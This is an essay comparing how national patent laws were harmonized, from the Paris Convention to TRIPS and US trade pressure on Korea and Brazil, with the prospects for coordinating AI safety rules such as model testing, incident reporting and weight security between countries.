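# What the harmonization of patent law suggests about coordinating AI safety rules between countries

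## Patents, harmonization and AI safety requirements

Patent law harmonization means making countries' patent laws more alike. It moved slowly for more than a century. The Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty on industrial property, required its members to treat foreign inventors like their own but left most of the content of patent law to each state. National laws continued to differ widely. *Compulsory Licenses for Cancer Drugs* reports that before 1995, more than 40 countries granted no patents on medicines. The states that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) then agreed to common minimum standards in the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS).

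Rules on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) are now uneven in a similar way. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) describes a growing number of laws, standards and codes, with firms unsure which they should comply with. The history of patent law may help show how such differences get resolved, because states with opposed interests did end up with common rules. Few writers have compared the two fields directly, so every parallel between them is an inference and needs its own evidence.

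### What a patent is and where it stops

A patent is a time-limited exclusive right to an invention. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the inventor publishes how the invention works and in return may stop others from making, using, selling or importing it, generally for 20 years from the filing date. After that, anyone may use it. The invention must be new and useful, and it must involve an "inventive step", meaning that a person with ordinary skill in the field would not have found it obvious.

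The usual economic argument for patents starts from how easily knowledge is shared. One person's use of an invention does not deprive anyone else of it, as Taubman, Wager and Watal point out in *A Handbook on the WTO TRIPS Agreement*, and without legal protection the inventor has trouble charging the people who copy it. Society may then invest too little in research. A patent addresses this by letting its owner charge more than competing copiers would, but some buyers then go without the invention.

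A national or regional office grants a patent under the law of a particular territory, and the patent applies only there and is enforced by that territory's courts. A company that holds a patent only in France can block imports into France, but it has no claim against a factory in Brazil that makes the product for Brazilians. *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision* describes a robust trade among poorer countries before 1995 in drugs from places that did not recognize the patents. Even where a patent applies, WIPO notes that the owner is mainly responsible for finding and pursuing infringers.

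### Why exporters and importers of technology disagree

When countries enforce each other's patents, money flows from countries that mostly buy or copy technology to countries that invent a great deal. Chin and Grossman (1988), in *Intellectual Property Rights and North-South Trade*, model this conflict with two firms, one in a technology-exporting "North" and one in a technology-importing "South". Both make the same good at the same initial cost and sell it in one world market. Only the Northern firm can do research, which lowers its production cost. The Southern firm copies the new method for free unless the South enforces the patent, which would force the firm to keep using the old method. The Northern firm takes this into account when it sets its research budget.

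Numbers make the result easier to see. In the model, cutting unit cost by an amount δ requires research spending of δ²/γ, so a higher γ means more productive research. Let γ equal 1, let the highest price any buyer would pay lie $10 above the old production cost, and let each country account for half of demand. The equations then give these values, in dollars:

| | South does not enforce | South enforces |
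|---|---|---|
| Northern research spending | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| Northern firm's profit after research | 12.5 | 20.0 |
| Southern firm's profit | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Buyers' surplus in each country | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| North's total (profit plus surplus) | 26.6 | 36.0 |
| South's total (profit plus surplus) | 28.1 | 20.0 |

In this example, enforcement raises research tenfold and lowers the market price, so buyers in both countries gain. The North gains 9.4 overall, but the South loses 8.1 because its manufacturer loses more than its buyers gain.

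In the model, the North benefits from enforcement in the South whatever the value of γ and the market shares. The South usually prefers to let its firm copy, except when research is very productive and Southern consumers buy a large share of the output. Whether enforcement benefits the world as a whole depends on how much research can save. Chin and Grossman found that when the possible savings are small, the world is better off with free copying, because the benefit of competition outweighs the loss from research that is never done.

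The model assumes that imitation costs nothing and that the South cannot invent, and both assumptions make it more likely to predict conflict. Some products would not exist without patents, and even a country with no laboratories gains from protecting those. But a small importing country has a further reason to withhold protection, since its market adds little to an inventor's expected income and its refusal to pay hardly slows research. The same logic applies to some rich countries. Stack (2008), in *International Patent Law*, considered whether Canada, where American companies hold most patents, should let patents cover later technology that American patents do not reach. Stack concluded that this would add very little incentive to invent and would impose a cost on Canada.

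### Four ways to align national laws

Suppose a company in North invents a heart drug. North grants drug patents for 20 years. South grants them for seven, as many developing countries did before TRIPS. To keep the arithmetic simple, the company files in both countries on the day the drug goes on sale. How soon a factory in South can legally sell copies there depends on what the two governments have agreed.

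| Agreement between North and South | What South must do | Wait for lawful copies in South |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; it may refuse foreigners a patent | None, if it refuses |
| National treatment | Give the company what a Southern inventor would get | 7 years |
| Minimum standard of 15 years | Lengthen its term to at least 15 years | 15 years |
| Identical rules with a 20-year term | Adopt the same term and the same tests as North | 20 years |
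| Mutual recognition of grants | Accept North's finding that the drug deserves a patent | 7 years |

National treatment forbids discrimination but does not set a level of protection. A country that grants no drug patents to anyone, including its own citizens, therefore complies. WIPO reports that people called the resulting differences between countries "asymmetries", and that the Paris Convention allowed states at different levels of development to choose different standards.

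A minimum standard only prevents countries from choosing weaker protection than the minimum. North may keep its 20 years, and South may go beyond 15. The WTO (2016) calls TRIPS a "minimum standards agreement" whose members may provide more extensive protection. Stack argues that minimum standards become necessary once states have accepted national treatment. A government that must treat foreigners and its own citizens alike can still weaken protection for everybody, and it loses little by doing so if its own people invent little.

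Identical rules go further than minimum standards because they prevent countries from exceeding the standard as well as falling short of it. Reichman and Dreyfuss (2007), in *Harmonization Without Consensus*, examined a proposal of this kind at WIPO. Its supporters called it "deep harmonization" and ideally wanted states to adopt the same definition of a new invention, the same test for an inventive step and the same rules on what a patent must disclose. Reichman and Dreyfuss opposed the plan, partly because no single threshold for an inventive step would suit countries with very different technical abilities. They also doubted that anyone yet knew which rules were best, and disagreed with each other about whether developing countries should make patents easy or hard to get.

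Mutual recognition changes who decides whether a drug deserves a patent. In the example, South keeps its seven-year term but gives up its own examination of the drug. If Southern examiners would have rejected the drug as an obvious variation on an old one, copies that would have been lawful at once must now wait until the patent expires. *Mutual recognition*, part of a guide from New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), warns that such arrangements require a high level of trust between countries. Without it, a government may fear that the other country's laxer decisions will undercut its own rules.

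Patent law has mostly avoided full mutual recognition. WIPO's *Summary of the Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property (1883)* explains that when one member state grants a patent, the others are not obliged to do the same. But patent offices do share work. MBIE's *Global Patent Prosecution Highway Programme* describes a scheme in which 27 offices can use one another's examinations to speed up their own, and says the scheme has been accepted largely because each office keeps the final decision.

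A few countries have gone further, through a one-way arrangement. EU Reporter lists Morocco, Tunisia, Cambodia, Georgia and Laos as having agreed to let patents from the European Patent Office (EPO) take effect on their territory, although none of them belongs to the organization that runs it. According to the EPO's *Validation system*, local law still governs these patents, and local courts make the final decisions on infringement and revocation.

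Writers differ over how much of this counts as harmonization. MBIE's *Formal cooperation* uses the word only for rules that are the same or substantially the same. Stack also counts a common minimum, even when states set different levels above it. Stack's broader definition fits patent history better, because TRIPS set minimum standards and let countries decide much of what went beyond them. National treatment alone meets neither definition, because two countries can grant it without reducing the differences between their laws.

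### AI safety requirements

An AI safety requirement is a legal duty on developers to assess, limit, report or secure against serious harm from AI models. The duties most important for international coordination apply to frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. One such duty is to test a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur break into a power company's network. Another is to report serious incidents to a regulator, so that other developers and governments learn of a failure before it recurs. A third is to secure the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and can often retrain it to remove its safeguards.

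A lax rule in one country can harm people in another because models and weights move easily across borders. If South requires no testing, a Southern developer may release a model that criminals then use against hospitals in North. If South requires no security, thieves may copy a model's weights from a Southern data centre and use them anywhere. North can write a strict law for its own developers and still suffer both harms. Companies may also take their business to countries with laxer rules, a practice that Faveri and colleagues call "regulatory venue shopping".

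Countries often harmonize rules to stop one another from exporting harm, such as pollution. Stack observes that this reason does not directly apply to patent law, where the effects that cross borders are mainly benefits. When South refuses to patent the heart drug, the Northern company loses sales and future research may suffer, but Northern patients can still buy the drug. By contrast, when South neglects the security of a dangerous model, people in both countries may be hurt. A government therefore has less to gain from lax AI rules than from free copying, at least where it expects to share in the damage. How much this helps depends on the weakest-link problem, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful participant.

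Enforcement also differs between patents and AI safety rules. A drug company has money at stake in each foreign market, so it will pay lawyers to find copies of its patented drugs. No one holds a comparable right to another developer's compliance with safety rules, so governments would have to do most of the monitoring themselves.

AI regulators could align their rules in the same ways. National treatment would subject foreign and domestic developers to the same tests, even if those tests were weak. A minimum standard would list the tests that every country must require, and identical rules would also fix the methods and pass marks. Under mutual recognition, a model that had passed in one country could be sold in another without being tested again. That would save developers money, but one regulator's mistake would carry over to every country that accepted its results.

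### Trade leverage, early movers and forum shifting

A country that an agreement would leave worse off needs another reason to join, and trade leverage can provide one. In the numerical example, enforcement costs the South 8.1 and brings the North 9.4, so the North could offer a tariff cut worth 9 to the South at an equal cost to itself, and both would gain. The North could also threaten tariffs that would cost the South 10, and the South would then give way and end up poorer than it began. Negotiators call both tactics issue linkage because they make a concession on one subject depend on another. Reichman and Dreyfuss describe the trade concessions that developing countries received with TRIPS as "side payments" against the higher price of knowledge.

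Countries that make rules early can influence others without negotiating a deal. A government that needs a law may copy an existing one, which MBIE's *Unilateral action* calls "unilateral adoption". Firms may also find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere than to run a separate version of their business for each country. According to Faveri and colleagues, a regulator who copies existing rules simplifies the regulatory landscape but entrenches those rules, good or bad. Similar laws do not prove influence, however, because two legislatures facing the same problem may reach the same answer independently.

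Forum shifting means moving a negotiation to an organization whose members, rules or sanctions favour the mover. Countries negotiated TRIPS under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, although WIPO already administered the Paris Convention. In trade talks, a country that makes concessions on patents can ask for better access to foreign markets in return. Reichman and Dreyfuss argue that a free-standing patent treaty at WIPO does not allow such compensation. Forum shifting and trade leverage therefore often occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure.

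### What one case can and cannot predict

TRIPS alone is enough to show that states with conflicting interests can accept binding common standards. A detailed history can also establish which conditions were present when states agreed and the order of events. If a government resisted drug patents for years and then changed its law weeks after a tariff threat, the threat is a plausible cause, but a change made before the threat needs another explanation.

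Patent harmonization is a single success, so it cannot prove that the conditions behind it are sufficient. Talks on AI rules could have trade leverage, early movers and a favourable forum and still fail because they lack some other advantage that patent law had. One such advantage may have been determined patent owners with money at stake abroad. The case also cannot prove that each condition was necessary, since there is no way to know how the talks of 1986 to 1994 would have gone without the trade threats. Studying patents because harmonization succeeded there introduces selection bias, since it leaves out fields where similar methods failed.

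Comparisons within patent history offer limited evidence on whether trade concessions mattered. The plan at WIPO for identical patent rules covered the same subject as TRIPS and involved many of the same states, but it offered reluctant countries no trade concessions. Those talks have been on hold since 2008, according to *A Brief History of the International IP Regime*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The contrast fits the view that concessions mattered, but two other differences could also explain it. The later plan asked for more than TRIPS had, and developing countries had by then experienced the drawbacks of TRIPS. Other fields can provide more evidence. Faveri and colleagues draw lessons for AI from nanomaterials, European environmental data, telecommunications and the architecture of the web.

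The patent record is therefore a reason to expect slow progress on AI safety rules if the talks offer reluctant governments nothing they want. Offering them a great deal would make agreement more likely, but we can't estimate how much more likely from a single case.

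## Divergent patent laws and the Paris Convention, 1850 to 1985

In 1870 an inventor who wanted to protect one machine across Europe and North America had to satisfy a different law in almost every country, and could get no patent in Switzerland or the Netherlands. Lawmakers disagreed even about what they owed inventors. Machlup (1958) describes four views in *An Economic Review of the Patent System*, a study for a US Senate committee. French law treated an invention as its creator's property. American law gave the inventor a right to a patent but left open whether the invention was property. In England a patent was still a royal favour in theory, although inventors regularly received one. Austrian law gave inventors no right to protection and treated a patent as a restriction on everyone else's "natural rights to imitate".

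Countries also differed in how they examined and published applications. Moy (1993) reports in *The History of the Patent Harmonization Treaty* that American officials examined applications from 1836 onwards, while France registered them without examination and Italy examined only inventions related to food and drink. Some countries published an invention as soon as the inventor applied, but Austria kept the description secret until the patent expired. France, Spain, Sweden and Italy refused to patent anything that was already public anywhere in the world, so publication in one country could prevent an inventor from getting a valid patent in another. Moy thinks governments mostly created such obstacles by accident.

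Countries created other differences on purpose, because a foreign-owned patent sends money abroad. Many required owners to "work" their patents, which meant making the product locally, and cancelled the patents of those who did not. French law even forbade imports of the patented product, so that only French factories could supply French buyers. Until 1897 an American patent lapsed as soon as a foreign patent on the same invention did, so that American manufacturers could use the invention freely as soon as their foreign competitors could.

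From 1793 to 1836 the United States refused patents to foreigners altogether, and its leaders encouraged the copying of European machinery, much of it British. The United States later campaigned harder than any other country for patents abroad, but it began industrializing as part of the "South" in Chin and Grossman's model.

### The attack on patents

By the middle of the century, patent owners in several countries were asking for stronger protection. Free traders responded by attacking patents altogether, as privileges that kept prices up much as tariffs did. They argued that an inventor's head start over imitators was usually reward enough, and that if one person did not make an invention, somebody else soon would. They also denied that patents bring secrets into the open, because an inventor who expects to keep a secret will not apply for a patent, so the public learns only what it would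 have found out anyway. Supporters relied on John Stuart Mill's argument of 1848 that a temporary monopoly was fairer than a state prize, because the reward would depend on how useful the invention was, its users would pay, and no official would have to decide the amount.

The opponents of patents came close to winning. The House of Lords passed a bill to cut the British patent term to seven years and make every patent owner license the invention to others. In 1868 Bismarck declared that he opposed patents. Most members of the Dutch parliament thought a good patent law was "an impossibility", and in 1869 the parliament repealed the country's 1817 patent law.

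The movement against patents then collapsed. Machlup dates the turn to 1873 and lists the reasons historians have given: a severe depression, the protectionism and nationalism that rose with it, a propaganda campaign by patent supporters, and their willingness to compromise. The compromise was compulsory licensing, under which an owner keeps the patent but must let others use the invention for a reasonable fee. The Lords' bill died in the House of Commons in 1874, and Germany adopted a single patent law for the whole empire in 1877. Japan, which had passed a patent law in 1872 and abolished it a year later, passed another in 1885. The Netherlands was the last to return to patents, with a law that dates from 1910 and took effect in 1912.

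Most of these countries adopted patent laws before any treaty required them to. Economic depression and domestic lobbying explain much of this early convergence, which is a reason to be cautious about crediting treaties with changes that governments might have made anyway.

### Switzerland and the German tariff threat

Switzerland was the only industrial country in Europe that had gone without a patent law throughout, and its legislature rejected proposals for one five times between 1849 and 1863. Moy explains why this suited the Swiss. Their consumers paid no extra for patented goods, and their manufacturers could copy any foreign invention. Swiss inventors took out patents abroad, and in some countries they took out more per head than inventors from any other nation. Because the Swiss market was small, these foreign patents probably gave them more reason to invent than Swiss patents would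 have.

Industry grew quickly in Switzerland and the Netherlands during their years without patents. Machlup did not accept this as proof that patents are unnecessary, since both countries could copy inventions that their neighbours' patent systems had encouraged. Going without patents works best for a small country whose larger neighbours have them.

Swiss voters rejected patents in 1882 but accepted them in 1887, and a patent law followed in 1888. The law required a mechanical model of every patented invention, which a chemist could hardly build for a dye-making process. As a result, much of the chemical and textile industry remained free to copy. Parliament dropped the requirement in 1907, after Germany threatened higher tariffs on certain Swiss products.

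Moy writes that Switzerland saw no advantage in a patent system until Germany made its threat, but this combines two separate events. By 1907, the Swiss had had a patent law for nearly twenty years. Machlup's dates support the narrower claim that the threat helped extend Swiss patents to chemistry. The 1888 law is harder to explain. Seckelmann (2011), in *From the Paris Convention (1883) to the TRIPS Agreement (1994)*, mentions considerable economic pressure on both Switzerland and the Netherlands from their treaty partners, but the first Swiss law still left out chemistry, the most contested industry. The order of events suggests that a specific tariff threat led Switzerland to cover chemistry, after more than twenty years of treaty membership had failed to do so.

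### How the Paris Convention worked

The Paris Convention grew out of world's fairs, where exhibitors showed new machines to people who might copy them. American firms threatened to stay away from the Vienna exhibition of 1873 unless Austria protected their exhibits. Austria promised temporary protection and hosted a congress on patents, which 158 people attended. According to Seckelmann, the congress wanted every "civilised" nation to adopt a patent law that met minimum requirements and to treat foreigners like its own citizens. In effect, it proposed a minimum standard about 120 years before TRIPS.

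A common patent law had proved impossible, so the diplomats who met in Paris in March 1883 could agree only on equal treatment and a few shared rules. Eleven states signed, including the Netherlands and Switzerland, which did not grant patents. The Convention put them under only a "moral" obligation to adopt a patent law.

Moy explains the result by comparing what firms and governments wanted. A firm that sells abroad wants strong patents everywhere, and its customers bear the cost. A government wants its own inventors to hold patents abroad, but it also has to consider what its consumers pay to foreigners. Both therefore favoured rules that made it easier to apply in other countries, and those rules passed easily. Governments refused to give up rules that kept money at home, such as working requirements. This is Moy's interpretation, inferred from which provisions succeeded. National treatment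 is the hardest provision to explain this way, because a government concerned only with money might have preferred reciprocity, which would have let it refuse patents to citizens of countries that granted none. Moy answers that reciprocity would have required officials to know the patent law of every other member, and that rules such as working requirements still let a government favour its own industry while formally treating everyone alike.

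To see how the modern rules work together, suppose a chemist applies for a patent on a dye in Brussels on 2 March 1970 and also wants protection in France.

Under national treatment, the French office must handle the application as it would a French citizen's. WIPO's text of the Convention also bars France from requiring the chemist to live or have a business there.

The right of priority gives the chemist twelve months to apply in France without losing the Belgian date. Suppose a rival applies in Paris to patent the same dye on 10 June 1970, and a journal describes the dye in September. The chemist applies in Paris on 15 February 1971. The office must judge this application as of the Belgian date, 2 March 1970, so neither the rival's application nor the article counts against it. If the chemist had waited until 3 March 1971, a day after the deadline, either could have defeated the application.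 The period was originally only six months, but even that removed most of the earlier risk that publishing an invention in one country would prevent a patent in another.

Once granted, each national patent is independent of the others. If a Belgian court later revokes the chemist's patent, the French one remains in force and its term does not change. A later revision of the convention added this rule, which ended laws like the American one that tied a patent's duration to that of its foreign counterpart. The rule also requires a competitor who thinks the patent is invalid to challenge it country by country.

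France may still act if the chemist imports the dye instead of making it there. The Convention first requires a wait of four years from the French application or three from the grant, whichever ends later. If France grants the patent on 1 June 1973, a local firm can apply for a compulsory licence from 1 June 1976. The authorities must refuse it if the chemist has a legitimate reason for the delay. The licence must also be non-exclusive, so the chemist can keep competing with the local firm. France may move to revoke the patent only if licences fail to cure the abuse, and not until two years after granting the first one. The original treaty only forbade members to cancel a patent merely because the owner imported the product, and otherwise left working requirements to national law.

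A government that thought another member was breaking these rules could do little about it. WIPO's *The Paris Convention for the Protection of Industrial Property* (1983) lists the duties of the International Bureau, the Convention's permanent office, as gathering information and statistics, carrying out studies, publishing a journal in French and answering members' questions. Seckelmann calls the Bureau a "law enforcement agency", but these duties do not support that description. Since 1967 the Convention has allowed one member to take another to the International Court of Justice, but a state may opt out of this when it joins, and no member has ever brought such a case. Even a government that won could only have held its opponent to the Convention's own rules, which did not require members to grant patents on medicines or to make patents last for any particular time.

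The Convention was easy to join because its obligations were light. The United States joined in 1887 and Japan in 1899. Germany stayed out at first because the union followed the French model of patent law, and joined in 1903 after the members had changed the rules in its favour on two points. The Convention had 92 members by 1983, but because its obligations were light, that number is a poor measure of how far it had brought national laws together.

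### Medicines and patent terms

The treatment of medicines shows how much freedom countries still had. France excluded medicines from patents in 1844, and Germany did the same in 1877. When the talks that produced TRIPS began in 1986, more than 50 countries still granted no patents on medicines. The figure for the years just before 1995 is lower, at more than 40, probably because some countries changed their laws during the talks.

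Several rich countries had only recently begun to allow patents on medicines, and published dates for the change conflict. West Germany began to patent medicines themselves, not just methods of making them, in 1968. Japan followed in 1976, though some accounts place its change in the 1960s. For Switzerland the published dates range from 1970 to 1977, but parliament passed the revised law in December 1976 and it took effect in 1978. Italy also changed its law in 1978. Spain passed a new patent law in 1986 but delayed its effect on medicines until 1992, though some accounts give 1995. The dates conflict partly because a country may patent a process for making a drug long before it patents the drug, or pass a law years before it applies. Whichever date is used, Switzerland built up a large drug industry before it allowed patents on medicines.

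Governments usually defended excluding medicines from patents on the ground that nobody should have a monopoly over something people need to stay alive. Machlup noticed that this fitted badly with the main argument for patents. If patents speed up progress, a country that excludes medicines gives up faster progress in a field where it presumably wants it. He suspected that the lawmakers had some doubts about whether patents speed up progress.

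Patent terms varied just as widely. In one country, patents lasted one year. Argentina granted them for 5, 10 or 15 years, and the Andean countries for 10. India protected methods of making medicines for at most 7 years. None of these terms breached the Convention, and TRIPS later set the first general minimum.

### Why the Patent Cooperation Treaty succeeded

Later negotiators had more success when they left the content of patent law alone. The Patent Cooperation Treaty of 1970, which took effect in 1978, deals with how inventors apply. The chemist in the example can file one international application within the twelve months of priority instead of a separate application for each country. A patent office then searches for earlier publications that might show the invention is not new, and WIPO publishes the application. The chemist can use the search report to decide which countries are worth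 the expense of translations and fees. The deadline for this decision is now usually 30 months from the first filing. After that, each national office applies its own law and may refuse the patent.

The treaty thus saved inventors money and spared patent offices some repeated work without requiring any government to grant a patent it did not want to. A state that refused patents on medicines could join and keep refusing them. Moy's account of the Paris Convention explains this success well, since firms and governments again wanted much the same thing. But the benefits were uneven. Moy notes that countries with few inventors have little to gain from easier applications abroad, and a cheaper procedure may also bring them more applications from foreigners. The treaty's success is evidence that states will readily cooperate on paperwork, but it is little evidence of whether they would accept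 a common rule that some of them expected to lose by.

### Developing countries try to loosen the Convention

By the 1950s economists had begun to question whether poorer countries should grant patents to foreigners at all. In a 1951 book on the international patent system, which Machlup quotes, Edith Penrose argued that a country with few industrial exports and few inventions to sell had nothing to gain from granting patents on what foreigners invented and made abroad. Its consumers would pay more, and its own inventors would get little in return. According to Moy, Penrose still thought some international patent rules were necessary to stop strong industrial countries from forcing oppressive patent agreements on weaker ones.

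Machlup and Penrose wrote *The Patent Controversy in the Nineteenth Century* in 1950, partly to correct the belief that nobody had criticized patents before. In 1958, Machlup concluded that no economist could say whether the patent system as a whole did more good than harm. If the United States had no patent system, he wrote, it would be irresponsible to recommend one on the evidence available. Critics of patents often quote this, but less often quote the next sentence, where he wrote that since the country had long had one, it would be equally irresponsible to recommend abolishing it. He applied this second judgement only to large industrial countries, and allowed that a small or mostly non-industrial country might reasonably decide otherwise.

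Machlup's study also gave arguments for patents. Published patents can give ideas to engineers in other industries who would never have looked for them. Some firms may also need protection before they will risk money on bringing an invention to market, even if somebody else would have invented it anyway. WIPO's director general, Arpad Bogsch, made a moral case for patents in the organization's 1983 history. He wrote that justice requires that inventors own rights in their inventions, and that inventions are the main source of economic and social development. This moral argument does not settle how long a patent should last or what it should cover, which were the points on which countries differed. It also leaves open Penrose's question of what a country gains when foreigners own nearly all the patents it grants.

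Governments of developing countries had much the same complaint. Most patents in their countries belonged to foreigners, who often used them to protect imports and did not build factories or pass on their knowledge. A 1975 United Nations report recommended revising the patent system, and WIPO held a conference on revising the Paris Convention, in sessions between 1980 and 1984. Developing countries wanted changes to the right of priority and room to depart from strict national treatment. They also sought wider recognition of inventors' certificates, under which socialist states paid inventors a reward instead of giving them a monopoly.

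Their most important demand was for exclusive compulsory licences. Under the existing text, a local firm that built a dye factory would still have to compete with the patent owner, who could undercut it with imports. An exclusive licence would have kept even the owner out of the market until the firm was established, which to the owner came close to losing the patent.

The industrial countries refused, and the conference ended without a revision. In parallel talks, developing countries also failed to obtain an international code on the transfer of technology. They had little to offer in return for either, because talks confined to patents left no room for trade concessions, and the industrial countries could keep the existing text.

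The same weakness hindered the industrial countries when they wanted stronger patents, because developing countries had just as little reason to agree. Seckelmann cites this deadlock as one reason governments added intellectual property to the GATT negotiations in 1986.

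## How the United States tied patents to trade, 1974 to 1994

Before the 1980s, an American company that found a foreign firm copying its invention usually complained to the local US embassy, which took up each case separately. If local law allowed the copying, the embassy could do little. To change the law, the company had to go through WIPO, where talks on the Paris Convention were heading for deadlock. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, writes that patent owners came to believe that neither route would work. They turned to Congress, which made weak patent protection abroad a reason for restricting access to the American market.

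### Section 301 and the business committees

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 let the president act against foreign governments that broke trade agreements or treated American commerce unfairly. A company or trade association could ask the US Trade Representative (USTR), who negotiates trade agreements for the president, to investigate. If talks with the foreign government failed, USTR could recommend tariffs or other sanctions. Early cases did not involve patents. In 1975, for example, American egg producers complained about a Canadian import quota, and Canada roughly doubled the quota.

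Congress also created committees for businesses to advise the government on trade. The most senior was the Advisory Committee on Trade Negotiations, whose members dealt directly with USTR. Its charter reserved places for labour, small business and consumers, but *Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?* (Drahos and Braithwaite, 2004) reports that in the 1980s presidents appointed executives from the largest companies. Sell traces the committee to President Nixon, who wanted a counterweight to the trade unions.

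Edmund Pratt, head of the drug company Pfizer, joined the committee in 1979 and became its chair in 1981. Pfizer had sold medicines in poorer countries since the 1950s, when few local firms could copy them, but by the 1970s many could. India's patent law of 1970 protected methods of making a drug but not the drug itself, so Indian firms found cheaper methods and sold the same medicines. A doctor who had worked in Nepal reported that Indian drugs there cost a tenth to a twentieth of the British price.

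Pfizer could afford these losses, since developing countries never provided much more than 10 to 12 percent of its sales. Drahos and Braithwaite think the industry worried more about Indian firms' exports, because their prices raised awkward questions about what patients paid elsewhere.

Pratt's committee persuaded USTR to create a senior post for investment in 1981, which gave patent owners an official to complain to. John Opel, the head of IBM, led the committee's task force on intellectual property. IBM wanted copyright for software as much as Pfizer wanted patents for drugs. The task force proposed writing intellectual property rules into the GATT, with binding dispute settlement. Until that was possible, the United States would negotiate with countries one at a time and threaten sanctions against those that refused.

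Pfizer also took its case to the public. In July 1982 the *New York Times* published an article called "Stealing from the Mind" under the name of the chair of Pfizer's international business. It accused Brazil, Canada, India, Italy and other countries of passing laws that allowed the taking of American inventions. Most of this copying broke no treaty, but the accusation appealed to a Congress alarmed by foreign competition. The American trade deficit grew from $31 billion in 1980 to $170 billion in 1987.

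### What Congress changed in 1984

The Trade and Tariff Act of 1984 made inadequate protection of intellectual property a ground for action under Section 301. A foreign government could now face tariffs for an "unreasonable" policy even if it had not violated US legal rights. The US Trade Representative (USTR) could also open an investigation without waiting for a company to complain, so companies did not have to accuse a government whose permission they needed to do business.

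Congress applied the same condition to the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which let about 3,000 products from 140 developing countries and territories enter the United States duty-free. The president could now consider a country's treatment of intellectual property when deciding whether it kept these benefits. Film companies had won a similar condition in a 1983 law on Caribbean trade, and a copyright lobbyist had noticed that "major pirates" in South-East Asia depended on the GSP.

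The United States granted the preferences voluntarily, so it could withdraw them more easily than it could raise the ordinary tariffs it had fixed under the GATT. Developing countries objected in 1985 that this use of the scheme was alien to its purpose of helping them export. Drahos and Braithwaite put the preferences withdrawn over intellectual property at $50 million for Mexico in 1987, $165 million for Thailand in 1989 and $80 million for India in 1992. Singapore received a favourable package in 1987 after improving its copyright law.

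### South Korea, 1985 and 1986

USTR opened an investigation of South Korea's intellectual property law on 4 November 1985, at President Reagan's request. According to the Reagan Library's *Determination Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (1986), Korean law denied patents on medicines and farm chemicals and gave no copyright protection to software. It also let Korean firms register foreign trademarks that were not well known in Korea. USTR was already investigating Korea's restrictions on foreign insurers, and negotiators settled the two cases together. The White House announced the deal on 21 July 1986, less than nine months after the intellectual property case began.

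According to the Trade Compliance Center's *Korea Intellectual Property Rights & Insurance Understandings*, the Korean government promised to send a patent bill to the National Assembly by the end of September 1986 and to start accepting applications for drug patents by 1 July 1987. These patents would last 15 years from the publication of the application. The government also agreed to limit its patent office's power to grant compulsory licences.

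Korea also promised to protect some older inventions. If an American company had patented a drug at home in 1982 and was still testing it in July 1987, it was probably too late to patent the drug in Korea, because the invention was no longer new. But under the agreement, Korean officials would keep copies off the market until 1997 unless the company consented. The promise covered only products patented in the United States after 1 January 1980 that nobody had yet sold there or in Korea, so a company with only a German patent got no protection from it.

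Korea made these promises without the United States imposing any tariffs. The threat of tariffs does not explain all of them, since Korean officials had told the Americans in July 1985, before the investigation began, that a new copyright bill was coming. The evidence that the threat mattered is stronger for drug patents, because Korean law still excluded them when the case opened and USTR required them before closing it. But the deal also covered insurance, so we can't tell from it how much Korea would have given up to settle the patent dispute alone.

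### The Intellectual Property Committee

Deals like Korea's changed one country's law at a time. The United States needed support from the European Community, Japan and Canada for a general agreement, and early in 1986 it had little. Clayton Yeutter, then the US Trade Representative, told Pratt and Opel that these governments were "under no pressure from their industry" and asked the two men whether they could change that.

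Pratt and Opel created the Intellectual Property Committee in March 1986. Its 13 members included four drug companies (Pfizer, Merck, Bristol-Myers and Johnson & Johnson) as well as IBM, DuPont, General Motors and Warner Communications. The members' chief executives called their counterparts abroad, and the committee sent delegations to Europe in June and to Japan in August.

The Europeans were hard to persuade. The European Commission had tried to align intellectual property standards within Europe, where Germany and Britain wanted stronger protection than Spain and Italy did. The Commission preferred a narrower GATT agreement against counterfeit goods. In Japan, companies and the trade ministry usually agreed on a position together, and both decided to wait and see.

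Drahos and Braithwaite report that companies in Europe and Japan eventually pressed their governments to act. Their guess is that the companies feared competition from manufacturers in poorer countries more than they feared American dominance. *International Patent Regime for Pharmaceuticals* (Hong, 2000) reports that cooperation between the committee and the main European and Japanese business federations led to a joint proposal, published in June 1988, for GATT rules on intellectual property.

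American companies disagreed too. Drug makers needed other countries to pass new laws, and a GATT agreement could require that. Film studios and publishers mainly wanted governments to enforce copyright laws they already had, and found Section 301 quicker. They also feared that negotiators would trade away their interests in a large deal. After some bad-tempered meetings with USTR, the studios and publishers agreed to support the GATT plan if the government kept using Section 301.

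Drahos and Braithwaite think this shows that a small group of businessmen captured American trade policy. Sell thinks that is too simple, because officials also shaped the lobby. Yeutter asked for the campaign abroad, and his staff had to win over the copyright companies. Sell's account better explains why firms with conflicting interests ended up on the same side, but capture remains a worry because the government depended on these firms for its evidence. Companies asked their foreign offices to estimate losses from copying, which gave offices with poor sales a reason to blame piracy, and USTR used the totals to decide which countries to pursue.

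### Brazil's medicines, 1987 to 1996

Brazil stopped granting patents on medicines in 1945 and on methods of making them in 1969. By 1985 it had one of the world's ten largest drug markets, with sales of $2 billion, according to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, which represented American drug companies, asked for a Section 301 investigation in June 1987.

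Talks failed, and on 21 July 1988 Reagan found Brazil's policy unreasonable. The White House said it would choose targets for sanctions from a list of imports worth at least $200 million. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported that at a hearing in September the drug makers asked for sanctions of $100 million to $150 million, the amount they said they were losing in Brazil each year.

Reagan settled for much less. *Proclamation 5885* (Reagan, 1988) announced duties of 100 percent on certain Brazilian paper products, drugs and consumer electronics from the end of October, affecting about $39 million of trade. A duty that doubles the price of a product usually ends most sales of it. Brazilian paper makers, who had copied no medicines, now had a reason to want a drug patent law.

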